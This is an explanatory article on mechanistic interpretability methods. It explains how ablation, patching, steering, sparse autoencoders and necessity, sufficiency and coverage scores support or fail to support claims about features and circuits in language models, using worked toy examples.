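# Necessity, Sufficiency, Coverage and False Discoveries in Feature-Based Claims about Model Mechanisms

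## Features, interventions and claims about mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computation inside it. Researchers typically make claims about parts of the network, such as that a particular direction represents "the text is in French", or that a few dozen connections produce the correct verb ending. They test these claims with interventions. They remove the part, add it where it was missing, or replace everything else and check whether the behaviour survives. These tests are easy to confuse, but a part can pass one and fail another.

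### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers. A stack of layers then changes these vectors step by step. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations. They vary with the input, while the weights stay fixed after training. Most current language models are transformers. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which move information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

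Neither component overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the sum after layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once attention has added its part (they leave out a rescaling step). So the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added. After the last layer the model converts the final vector into one score per token in its vocabulary, called a logit, and the logits into probabilities for the next token.

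Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can subtract one contribution and leave the others in place. But every later component takes the altered sum as input, so a small edit can change a lot downstream.

### Sparse autoencoders

A single entry of an activation vector often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it a poor unit of explanation. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or units inside the network that they claim represent a property of the input or of the computation. Definitions vary in strictness. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's activation both predict a concept and matter causally to it, so calling something a feature in their sense is already a claim about how an experiment would turn out. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability, call any subspace of the representation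 a feature and leave its meaning to be established.

A common tool for finding many candidates at once is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate, smaller network trained on the activations from one place in the model. Its encoder turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers, $z = \sigma(W_{\text{in}}h + b_{\text{in}})$, in which almost every entry is zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as a weighted sum of fixed directions, $\hat h = W_{\text{out}}z$. Training penalises the gap between $h$ and $\hat h$ and keeps the number of active entries small. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, with its own direction and, on any given input, its own activation value. Dictionaries of latents can be large, and *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) includes a latent numbered 102,779.

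In a toy example, the activation is h = (3, 4.5) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). A simple encoder takes the dot product of h with each direction and gets 3, 4.5 and 5.4. A "top-k" SAE keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 1, z = (0, 0, 5.4), and the decoder returns 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32). The reconstruction error is h minus this output, or (−0.24, 0.18). Top-k SAEs for real models commonly keep between 32 and 150 latents per token, according to Barez and colleagues.

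This training does not test whether later layers use a latent's direction. Joshi and colleagues also point out that quite different dictionaries can score about equally well. A person or a second language model labels the latent afterwards ("sentiment", "legal language") by reading the texts on which it is most active. A latent is thus only a candidate feature. Distinguishing latents from features makes it easier to see whether anyone has tested the label, though some papers, such as *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), treat the two words as synonyms.

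Researchers also make claims about larger units, such as circuits. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that they claim produces a behaviour. Its nodes may be attention heads, whole MLPs or individual latents.

### Ablation, patching and steering

Three operations recur in the experiments. Each edits activations partway through a run without changing the weights. The later layers then compute from the edited values, and the experimenter compares the new output with the original.

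Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, its mean over a dataset, or its value on another input. In the toy case, setting the third latent to zero means subtracting 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activation, which leaves only the reconstruction error. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider the mean slightly more principled than zero, because an activation of zero has no special meaning. They add that both tend to push the network further from its ordinary states than a value from another input does.

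Patching copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda's example uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves the output of one component, such as an MLP. The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt, replaces that MLP's output with the saved one, lets the rest of the model run as usual, and measures how far the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Repeating this for every component shows where the difference between the prompts matters.

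What such a map can contain depends on the second prompt. If the source were an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence, the same procedure would locate where the model handles language, but not where it handles the landmark. The direction of copying also matters. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour (Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising), while copying the other way tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation (noising). Latents can be patched in the same way. If the third latent of the toy SAE has the value 2 on some other input, patching in that value adds (2 − 5.4) × (0.6, 0.8) to the activation, which becomes (0.96, 1.78).

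Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation. For example, adding four times the third direction turns (3, 4.5) into (5.4, 7.7). The researcher chooses the size of the edit, since no second input determines it. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) describe a published experiment that used a multiplier of roughly twice the length of the residual-stream vector. They warn that pushing a feature well outside its natural range, the values it takes on ordinary inputs, may trigger downstream computation that the model does not normally use.

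### Measuring the result

Suppose on the Colosseum prompt the logit for "Rome" is 8 and the logit for "Paris" is 5. The logit difference is 3, which makes Rome about twenty times as probable as Paris. If an ablation lowers the Rome logit to 6, the difference falls to 1, and Rome becomes less than three times as probable as Paris. Accuracy, the share of prompts on which the model's top answer is correct, does not change on this prompt because Rome still comes first. A study that reports only accuracy can therefore miss a large effect.

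The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole probability distribution before the edit, P, with the distribution after it, Q:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. If Rome and Paris were the only possible answers, it would be about 0.17 in this example. It reflects changes in the probability of every token, including tokens unrelated to the question, and doesn't show whether the edit helped or hurt the right answer. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend the logit difference, partly because it can reveal components that reduce the model's preference for the correct answer.

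Researchers can compute precision and recall when they already know the mechanism, for instance because they built the network by hand. Suppose the known mechanism has ten components, and a search method reports eight components, six of which are correct. Its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Both measures count every component equally, regardless of how much it contributes to the output.

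The null hypothesis is the uninteresting explanation that a researcher tries to rule out, such as "ablating this latent does no more damage than ablating any other latent that is active equally often". A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of an effect at least as large as the one observed. If 20 out of 1,000 randomly chosen comparison latents do as much damage as the tested one, the p-value is about 0.02. This does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 2% chance of being true. The calculation also applies only to a single planned test, because a search through thousands of latents will produce small p-values by chance.

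### One claim, six questions

Suppose a researcher trains an SAE on a language model, notices that latent 512 is active on enthusiastic film reviews, and claims that latent 512 is how the model detects sentiment. This example is hypothetical, but Tigges et al. (2023) made a similar kind of claim in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, arguing that a single direction mostly captures sentiment across a range of tasks. The claim about latent 512 treats at least six separate questions as one.

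1. Does the latent track sentiment?
2. Is it necessary for the model's sentiment judgements?
3. Is it sufficient for them?
4. How much of the behaviour does it cover?
5. Is its effect specific to sentiment?
6. Is it the only such mechanism in the model?

Loose wording of this sort seems to be common. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supported. They call these gaps "potential", which is fair because an author who writes "encodes" may intend only a modest claim.

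Only the question about tracking can be answered without an intervention. The researcher checks whether latent 512 separates positive from negative texts, using labelled texts that played no part in finding it. The texts need to be varied, because if they are all film reviews, the latent may be tracking exclamation marks or the word "masterpiece". Even a perfect score would not answer the other questions, because activations can carry information that no later layer uses. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) classes its result as correlational even for an SAE whose latents match the directions of the true features with a precision of 1.00.

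To test necessity, the researcher ablates latent 512 while the model judges reviews and measures the fall in the logit difference between "positive" and "negative". This fall means little unless it is compared with the effect of ablating randomly drawn latents of similar size and frequency. If there is no fall, the result is ambiguous, because another component may hold the same information or take over once latent 512 is gone. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning, limits the inference: "Ablation suggests necessity on a distribution; steering suggests sufficiency in a context." Joshi and colleagues take a stricter view, in which necessity concerns a particular input (how would the model have judged this review without latent 512?) and the answer depends on what the researcher holds fixed, such as whether later layers are free to compensate.

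To test sufficiency, we make the opposite edit. Given two matched sentences, "The film was wonderful" and "The film was dreadful", we copy the value of latent 512 from the first run into the second and check whether the verdict moves all the way to positive or only part of the way. Che and Li favour this design because the copied value is one that the latent takes on natural text. Steering with a large multiplier tests only whether the direction can change the output, a weaker property they call control. A latent may be necessary without being sufficient. If the model needs both 512 and some signal that the text expresses an opinion, then supplying 512 in a weather report will have no effect.

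An average effect is a poor guide to coverage, because a mean fall of 1 in the logit difference could come from a fall of 1 on every review, or from a fall of 10 on one review in ten and no change on the rest. Barez and colleagues define a coverage score as the share of inputs on which the intervention has an effect above some threshold. Researchers should report this score and, separately, how much of the effect the latent accounts for on each input. The test set also has to include every kind of text that a claim about "sentiment" implies, such as sarcasm, faint praise and complaints about restaurants.

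Ablating feature 512 might damage sentiment judgements only because it damages the model's performance in general. To check for specificity, the researcher runs the same ablation while the model does grammar, arithmetic or topic classification. Barez and colleagues divide the effect on the target behaviour by the summed effects on the target and a set of control behaviours. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* uses the ratio of the drop in the target feature to the average change in all the others, where a value near 1 indicates general damage. Some studies combine several of these requirements. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a latent counts as causal only if its effect is large enough, exceeds the effect of control latents that fire about as often, and is specific to the concept.

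The last question is whether latent 512 is the only way the model detects sentiment, as the phrase "how the model detects" implies. Latent 512 could pass every test so far, and a second latent two layers later could pass them too. To check, a researcher can ablate 512 and search again, train another dictionary, and try other layers and directions that no SAE produced. Joshi and colleagues note that a claim of uniqueness has to rule out the alternatives within a defined class of mechanisms, so the claim should name the class. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the possibility that one shared direction does not capture everything about sentiment, and looks for further structure that depends on usage. A researcher who has searched one dictionary at one layer can claim only that 512 is the sole sentiment latent found there.

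## Theory: what necessity, sufficiency and coverage mean

Before testing whether a component is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour, a researcher has to decide which components the test may alter, what value replaces each removed activation, and how to measure the behaviour. Necessity and sufficiency are then two scores computed from the same kind of run. A component can score very high on one and very low on the other, and most of the theory concerns when and why this happens.

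### Two scores for a set of components

Let U be all the components within the scope of the test, for example every attention head and MLP in the model, and let S be some of them. Each component has a stated replacement value, such as its mean activation over a dataset. Write P(K) for the model's performance (say, its logit difference) when the components in K compute as usual and every other component in U takes its replacement value. P(U) is then the performance of the intact model, and P(∅) is the performance with the whole scope replaced. The two scores are

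$$N(S)=\frac{P(U)-P(U\setminus S)}{P(U)-P(\varnothing)},\qquad F(S)=\frac{P(S)-P(\varnothing)}{P(U)-P(\varnothing)}.$$

N(S) is the share of the performance that is lost when the researcher removes S. F(S) is the share that remains when only S is still computing, so it is a normalised measure of faithfulness.

On the Colosseum prompt, the intact model's logit for "Rome" is 3 higher than its logit for "Paris". Suppose this difference falls to 1 when one MLP is removed, to 0.6 when only that MLP is kept, and to 0 when everything is replaced. Then N = (3 − 1)/3, or about 0.67, and F = 0.6/3 = 0.2. These scores depend on the replacement values. If the replacements came from the Louvre prompt, replacing everything might lower the difference to −3, and a fall of 2 logits would then count as a third of the performance instead of two thirds.

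Removing S and keeping only what lies outside S are the same run. Putting U∖S in place of S in the formula for F therefore gives

$$F(U\setminus S)=\frac{P(U\setminus S)-P(\varnothing)}{P(U)-P(\varnothing)}=1-N(S),$$

or N(S) = 1 − F(everything outside S). So the necessity score of S depends entirely on how well the rest of the model manages without it, and it carries no information about what S can do alone. The scores for S are equal only when F(S) and F(U∖S) add up to 1. The identity also needs the same replacement values on both sides. It fails for a study that removes S with zeros but tests S alone against a background of means.

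*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) defines necessity in the same way for a model's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. A set of inputs is sufficient if the prediction from that set alone is within a tolerance ε of the full prediction, and necessary if the prediction from all the other inputs is within ε of the baseline. The paper shows that a sufficient set need not be necessary, because the other inputs may also include important ones. It also proves that a sufficient set must overlap with every necessary set if it stays sufficient whatever inputs are added to it and ε is less than half the distance between the full prediction and the baseline. If the two sets did not overlap, removing the necessary set would leave the whole sufficient set in place. The prediction from the remaining inputs would then have to be within ε of both the full prediction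 and the baseline, which is impossible when ε is that small.

The condition about adding inputs matters because performance can fall when more components are active. A component that makes the correct answer less likely has a negative N, and a set that leaves such components out can have an F above 1. The scores are therefore safer to read as normalised differences than as percentages of a mechanism.

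### AND, OR and adder gates

The clearest disagreements appear with only two inputs. Suppose A and B are both active with value 1, the replacement value is 0, and the output combines A and B by one of three rules.

| Gate | Output with both | Output with A alone | F(A) | N(A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR (either input is enough) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| AND (both inputs are needed) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Adder (the inputs sum) | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

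B gets the same scores as A in every row. A researcher who only removes components would dismiss both inputs of the OR gate, and one who only inserts them would dismiss both inputs of the AND gate, even though each gate's output depends only on its two inputs. In an adder, N and F are equal for each input even if the inputs contribute different amounts. With contributions of 1 and 1.5, the first input has N = F = 0.4 and the second has N = F = 0.6.

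*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws two corollaries for methods that search a network for the connections behind a behaviour. Such a search can use noising (here, copying activations from a corrupted prompt into the normal run) or denoising (the reverse). For a single input that feeds a gate directly, noising measures N and denoising measures F. Deeper in a network, denoising matches F less closely, because it lets later components respond to the restored activation, while F holds them at their replacement values. The first corollary, which follows from the table, is that both methods recover all the inputs of adders, but only noising recovers all the inputs of AND gates and only denoising recovers all the inputs of OR gates.

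When a search cannot fully recover a gate, the inputs it returns depend on the algorithm. A greedy search tries connections one at a time and permanently discards any whose removal has little effect. With noising at an OR gate, it removes A, finds no change and discards A. Removing B then changes the output, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A instead. Other methods use gradients to estimate each connection's effect with all the others intact, so they miss both inputs.

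By the second corollary, the smallest set of connections with perfect faithfulness contains every input of the AND gates and adders but only one input from each OR gate. The smallest set with perfect completeness, which Chen and colleagues measure by how badly the model performs once the circuit is removed, contains every input of the OR gates and adders but only one from each AND gate. Their toy network adds the output of an AND gate (inputs A1 and A2) to that of an OR gate (inputs A3 and A4), so the output is 2 when all four inputs are active. The set {A1, A2, A3} reproduces the full output, so F = 1, but removing it leaves A4 active and the output at 1, so N = 0.5. The set {A1, A3, A4} has F = 0.5 and N = 1. Each set omits one of the mechanism's four inputs, so a search that rewards small size can favor sets that leave out a real part of the mechanism.

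Chen and colleagues looked for these gates in the language model GPT-2 small, on prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They assigned a connection to an AND gate if only the noising search found it, to an OR gate if only the denoising search did, and to an adder if both did. Removing a single OR connection had little effect on the output, but this is nearly true by definition, because the noising search had already failed to find those connections. Better evidence is that the inputs to an OR gate were nearly always attention heads to which earlier work had assigned the same role, while the inputs to an AND gate usually had different roles.

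The variation between runs also fits the theory. Chen and colleagues repeated each search with 30 random seeds and counted the connections on which pairs of circuits differed. They tested a method that learns which connections to keep. For circuits of 1,000 connections on these prompts, its circuits differed on about 90 more connections when it used noising alone than when it combined noising with denoising. Removing the combined circuits also damaged the model more than removing noising circuits of the same size. However, their faithfulness was about the same, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes the combined circuits hard to present as better. The labels also depend on the relative sizes of the circuits. If the noising circuit is much larger than the denoising circuit, some adder connections count as AND connections, so Chen and colleagues compare circuits of equal size.

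Even the combination can miss components when gates feed into other gates. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least two of three inputs are active, and all three are active. Removing any one input doesn't change the output, and neither does restoring any one input from an all-zero state. Each input therefore has N = 0 and F = 0, although the three together produce the entire output. Only tests on pairs reveal their effect. Chen and colleagues' analysis avoids this case by assuming that each gate connects directly to the output. Testing every combination of components soon becomes infeasible as their number grows.

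### Why patching and ablation can disagree

A second source of disagreement needs no logic gates. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, studies a model in which the residual stream is a base term plus several contributions. Each contribution is a fixed direction multiplied by a coefficient α_i(x) that varies with the input x. The model gives one answer if a linear score is positive and the other if it is negative. Let β_i be the amount that one unit of contribution i adds to the score. Take an input x_A with a positive score and an input x_B with a negative one. Copying contribution i from the x_A run into the x_B run changes the score for x_B by

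$$\beta_i\,[\alpha_i(x_A)-\alpha_i(x_B)],$$

whereas deleting the contribution changes it by

$$-\beta_i\,\alpha_i(x_B).$$

The patching effect depends on the contrast between the two inputs, while the ablation effect depends only on the level of the contribution on x_B. Under Khemais's dissociation theorem, neither effect bounds the other, so we can't infer the size of the ablation effect from a large patching effect.

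Khemais illustrates the gap with a redundancy case. Three contributions with β = 1 each have a coefficient of 1 on x_A and −0.5 on x_B, and the score on x_B is −1. Patching any one of them adds 1.5, which raises the score to 0.5 and flips the answer. Ablating any one adds 0.5, which raises the score only to −0.5 and leaves the answer unchanged. Each contribution is therefore sufficient to produce the other answer, but no single one is necessary for the original answer. Nothing in this model compensates for an ablation, although researchers tend to read this pattern as self-repair, in which other components do compensate.

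He attributes the pattern to redundancy, but the choice of replacement value also contributes. The patch replaces −0.5 with 1, whereas the ablation replaces it with 0. If the ablation also used the value from x_A, the two edits would be identical and the dissociation would disappear. The contributions in fact add until the final step turns the score into a yes-or-no answer. Researchers who find a strong patching effect and a weak ablation effect should therefore repeat both edits with the same replacement value, and report the change in score alongside the number of flipped answers, before inferring that the component has a backup.

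The word "weight-space" in the title refers to ablations that edit the model's weights and so affect every input. Khemais proves that, for a single component, such an edit and the matching edit to the activation give identical values everywhere downstream. His assumptions that the base term and the other contributions stay the same after an ablation are more restrictive, because removing an attention head from a transformer changes the input to the MLP in the same layer. He derives a formula for that interaction. In small transformers trained on an artificial task, the simple model predicted behaviour less well as the interaction grew.

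### Two definitions of a complete circuit

Researchers use the word "complete" for two different properties of a circuit. Wang and colleagues, who traced how GPT-2 small arrives at "Mary" in the sentence above, required the circuit C to match the full model under every further knockout. That is, for any subset K of the circuit,

$$P(C\setminus K)\approx P(U\setminus K).$$

Later work often requires only that performance collapse after removal, so that P(U∖C) ≈ P(∅) or, equivalently, N(C) ≈ 1. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) defines a complete circuit this way, as one whose ablation does as much damage as ablating the entire scope.

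The knockout definition is stronger. If K is empty, it requires the circuit alone to perform like the full model, so F(C) = 1. If K is the whole circuit, it requires the model without the circuit to perform like a model with everything replaced, so N(C) = 1. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that completeness therefore implies both sufficiency and necessity, and suggests using these weaker criteria instead, partly because redundant circuits make full completeness hard to achieve.

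A circuit can pass both of the weaker criteria and still leave out a backup. Suppose A, B and D are all active, and the output is 1 if A and at least one of B and D are active. A researcher who reports the circuit {A, B} has left out the backup, D.

| Run | Active components | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | A, B, D | 1 |
| Circuit alone | A, B | 1 |
| Model without the circuit | D | 0 |
| Circuit without B | A | 0 |
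| Full model without B | A, D | 1 |

The second and third rows give F = 1 and N = 1, so the circuit is sufficient, necessary and complete in the removal sense. The last two rows differ, so it fails the knockout test. The circuit implies that disabling B stops the behaviour, which is wrong because of D. The removal test doesn't detect D because removing A already disables everything, so even {A} alone is complete by that definition.

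Chen and colleagues still choose the removal definition because the knockout definition is hard to test. A circuit with 20 components has more than a million subsets to knock out, and earlier authors had warned that a small sample of them gives an unreliable estimate. The removal definition therefore takes less computation but covers backups less well. A paper that calls its circuit complete should state which definition it tested and, for the knockout version, how many subsets it tried.

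### Pearl's probabilities and coverage

The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already given necessity and sufficiency a probabilistic form in 1999. Let x mean that a cause is present and x′ that it is absent, and let y and y′ mean the same for an outcome. Write y_x for the event that the outcome would occur if someone set the cause to "present", and y′_{x′} for the event that it would not occur if someone set the cause to "absent". Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, give Pearl's definitions as

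$$\mathrm{PN}=P(y'_{x'}\mid x,y),\qquad \mathrm{PS}=P(y_x\mid x',y').$$

The probability of necessity, PN, applies to cases where cause and outcome both occurred, and is the chance that the outcome would have been absent without the cause. The probability of sufficiency, PS, applies to cases where neither occurred, and is the chance that supplying the cause would have produced the outcome. The joint probability of necessity and sufficiency, PNS, is the chance that the outcome would follow the cause both ways. As *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) points out, it is a weighted sum of the other two:

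$$\mathrm{PNS}=P(x,y)\,\mathrm{PN}+P(x',y')\,\mathrm{PS}.$$

To compare these with N and F, let B be active on a random half of all inputs, independently of A. In the OR gate, A has PN = 0.5, because removing A changes the output only when B is inactive, and PS = 1. In the AND gate, A has PN = 1 and PS = 0.5. The ordering is the same as in the table of gates, but the differences are smaller because B varies. PNS is 0.5 for both gates, so it cannot distinguish them on its own.

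PS and F can still differ sharply. If B is always active in the AND gate, supplying A always produces the outcome, so PS = 1, but F(A) remains 0 because that test switches B off. PS keeps the background found in real cases, while F replaces it. For the hypothetical sentiment latent, PS would be tested by inserting the latent into a negative film review, and F by running it with every other component held at its mean. A paper that claims sufficiency should state which background it used. PS is undefined when no input lacks both the cause and the outcome.

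Watson and colleagues define sufficiency and necessity in a second way, which leads to coverage. They measure the sufficiency of a condition by how often the outcome occurs when the condition holds, P(y | x), and its necessity by how often the condition holds when the outcome occurs, P(x | y). They compare these to the precision and recall of a classifier. Both are computed over inputs, whereas the precision and recall of a circuit are computed over components. Suppose a model judges 1,000 reviews positive. The latent is active on 100 of these, and removing it would have changed the verdict on each of the 100. Pearl's PN is 1, because the latent was decisive wherever it was active, but the necessity score of Watson and colleagues is 0.1, because the latent was inactive on the other 900 reviews.

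Coverage depends on the second number and on the size of the effect on each input. If a latent is active on all 1,000 reviews but supplies a tenth of the logit difference on each, it has complete coverage of the inputs but poor coverage of the effect. Watson and colleagues extend the count to sets of conditions, counting an input as covered if at least one condition in the set holds. They also describe a trade-off in which a stricter standard for sufficiency leaves fewer conditions in the set and lowers the share of outcomes that the set covers.

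### Necessity for a particular input

Pearl's PN concerns what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Joshi and colleagues place such counterfactual statements on the top rung of Pearl's causal ladder, for example "this review would have received a different verdict without the latent". The middle rung holds statements about the effects of intervening, such as "ablating the latent lowers accuracy over a set of reviews". The bottom rung holds statements about association, such as "the latent is more active on positive reviews". Evidence from the lower rungs does not establish a counterfactual statement.

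An average effect can hide effects on individual prompts. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 prompts correctly, and ablating a component makes it answer only the other 50 correctly. The average effect on accuracy is zero, even though the ablation changed the outcome on every prompt.

In medicine, counterfactuals are out of reach because nobody can observe the same patient at the same moment with and without a drug. With a neural network, a researcher can come close to this comparison by running the same prompt twice with the same random seed and ablating a component in only one run. Joshi and colleagues still consider counterfactual claims largely unverifiable at present, because answering them requires a model of what stays fixed. That seems too strong for a fully specified question, such as what this network would output on this prompt if head 7 were set to its mean value and everything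 after it were recomputed, since running the network gives the answer. Their objection does hold for the looser claim that the head was necessary, which doesn't specify what value replaces the head's output or what is recomputed.

### Overdetermination and preemption

Philosophers have long known two situations in which a simple counterfactual test fails to find a cause. In overdetermination, several pathways are active at once and each would have been enough to produce the outcome, as in the OR gate. In preemption, one pathway produces the outcome and prevents a backup from acting. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Mueller (2024) argues that interpretability methods have the same weakness, because most of them change something inside the network and measure whether the output changes. When several causes are independently sufficient, such methods can miss some of them.

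A small network shows how the two situations differ. A copies the input, B copies the input only while A is inactive, and the output is 1 if either is active. On an input of 1, A is active and B is inactive. If a researcher removes A, B switches on and the output stays at 1. Both components have N = 0 and F = 1, as in the OR gate, although only A produced the output in the unedited run. Two checks distinguish the cases. The researcher can look at B's activation in the unedited run, which is 0 here and 1 in the OR gate. The researcher can also remove A while holding B at its value from that run. The output then falls to 0, which shows that A produced the original output of 1.

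Researchers can hold B fixed to study how the network normally works, or let B respond to study what would happen if A failed. Ablation studies of real language models usually let other components respond, and some models contain backup heads that become more active when the main heads are removed.

Mueller's other concern is that causal dependence in neural networks is generally not transitive. Suppose changing A moves B from 1 to 2, and the output is positive whenever B is above 0. B depends on A, and the output depends on B because setting B to 0 would change it, but changing A does not affect the output. A researcher who tests each link separately and joins the significant ones into a diagram could draw a path from A to the output that carries no effect, so the whole path needs its own test.

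Trained models show signs of overdetermination. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) searched transformers for small sets of components that can produce a prediction alone. The search succeeded on 89 percent of predictions when it started from a known set of required components and on 85 percent when it started from random components, with a median size of six in both cases. Where both starts succeeded, the two sets had an average overlap (shared members divided by all members) of 0.31, against 0.0004 for random sets of the same sizes. About a fifth of the pairs had no member in common. Each of these sets would have a high F, so a paper that found one could correctly call it sufficient, but not the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that a search can return structurally different circuits that work interchangeably when only the inputs vary. That paper leaves open whether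 circuits built from features have the same problem.

### When several explanations fit

If two explanations pass every test, the tests cannot decide between them, and collecting more of the same data will not help. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of evidence would single out one value. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the idea to explanations of neural networks. (The title recalls a study in which a standard brain-imaging analysis reported activity related to social emotions in a dead salmon.) The paper describes an interpretability task by three choices:

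- a distribution μ over queries, such as "what does the model output if this activation is set to 1?"
- a set ℰ of admissible explanations, such as all subsets of the attention heads
- a discrepancy D, which measures how far the answer an explanation gives is from the network's own

The error of an explanation e is its average discrepancy over the queries,

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D(q(\text{network}),\,S_e(q))\big],$$

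where S_e(q) is the answer that e gives to query q. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation has the lowest error, apart from differences that the researcher has agreed to ignore. Faithfulness fits this scheme, with circuits as the explanations and a single kind of query, namely the output with everything outside the circuit ablated.

The paper uses the scheme to distinguish four ways an explanation can fail. Estimation error covers results that change with the random seed or dataset, and missing corrections for the number of tests. Misspecification means that even the best admissible explanation fits poorly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth failure is measuring one thing and claiming another, for example by showing that a simple classifier can read a concept from the activations and concluding that the network computes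 with that concept. A larger sample reduces estimation error but not non-identifiability, so in the OR gate F would still be 1 for both A and B after a million more prompts.

The paper traces non-identifiability to two sources with different remedies. In predictive methods such as classifiers and SAEs, the source is underspecification, meaning that the data allow many models, and narrowing the set of admissible explanations helps. In causal methods, the source is overdetermination, and the remedy is to use more varied interventions.

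The paper works through the second remedy on a network where A and B both copy a binary input and the output is A OR B. The candidate circuits are ∅, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. On faithfulness alone, the last three have zero error. Requiring the smallest circuit leaves {A} and {B}, and since swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, no impartial rule can choose between them. Queries that set A or B to a chosen value can separate the candidates. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit {B} predicts 0 because it doesn't contain A. The same test on B rules out {A}, leaving only {A, B}. When at least one candidate answers every query correctly, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will separate the pathways.

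Some researchers hold that a network implements one true algorithm, whether or not current methods can find it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that this may be true, but argues that these realists have the most reason to care about identifiability, because claiming to have found the algorithm requires evidence that rules out the others. The realist position is defensible in the OR example, because both pathways exist and the richer queries find both. It is harder to defend for high-level descriptions, because a researcher has to choose how to map activations to an algorithm's steps. With a flexible enough mapping, a network can pass patching tests for an algorithm it does not implement.

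Another proposal is to choose the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when theories fit equally well. The paper treats this preference as a legitimate assumption to build into the set of explanations. But in the OR example, {A} and {B} are symmetric, so simplicity gives no reason to prefer either, and exhaustive searches of small networks have found many incompatible circuits that are both faithful and minimal. Preferring small circuits can also lead to the wrong answer, because the correct circuit {A, B} is larger than its two rivals and will be rejected unless the tests include interventions on A and B. It is safer to use simplicity to break ties between explanations that have already passed knockout tests than to make it part of the search.

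The remaining reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Joshi and colleagues object that success on a test task is evidence of success at a wider goal only if the test rules out explanations that would pass it but fail at the goal. They cite classifiers built on SAE latents that stopped working when the data changed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that a benchmark of usefulness can produce false positives if it has no comparison with a null model. Neither objection applies to someone who uses a method only on the kind of input they tested it on, and Joshi and colleagues accept that different uses need different degrees of uniqueness. They suggest that steering may work with a whole group of related directions, whereas editing a single fact requires the individual ones. In the two-pathway network, an engineer can switch the behaviour on using either A or B alone,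 but has to find both to switch it off.

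## Experiments that remove or insert features

In experiments on real models, removing a feature has sometimes had no effect even though the model uses it, and inserting one has sometimes produced the expected effect through a pathway that the model does not normally use. The effect of removing a feature also depends on the value that replaces it.

### Zero, mean or another input's value

Suppose an attention head's output along some direction is 12 on French prompts and 8 on English prompts, and each unit adds 0.5 to the logit difference between a French and an English next word. On a French prompt, replacing the value of 12 in four different ways gives four different results.

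| Replacement | New value | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 6 |
| Mean over equal numbers of both kinds of prompt | 10 | 1 |
| Value from an English prompt | 8 | 2 |
| Value from another French prompt | 12 | 0 |

Replacing the head's output with zero measures the head's total contribution. That includes the 8 units it supplies in either language. Later layers may rely on those units as a constant, so zeroing the head can break the model in ways unrelated to French. Replacing the output with its mean measures what is lost when the head stops varying with the input. Replacing it with a value from another run (resampling) measures how much depends on the difference between two particular inputs. Resampling at random from the whole dataset would give an average fall of 1 here, the same as replacing with the mean, but only because the effect is linear. In a real network,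 the average over many resampled runs can differ from the result of a single run at the mean. The mean may also be a value that the head never takes, as 10 is here.

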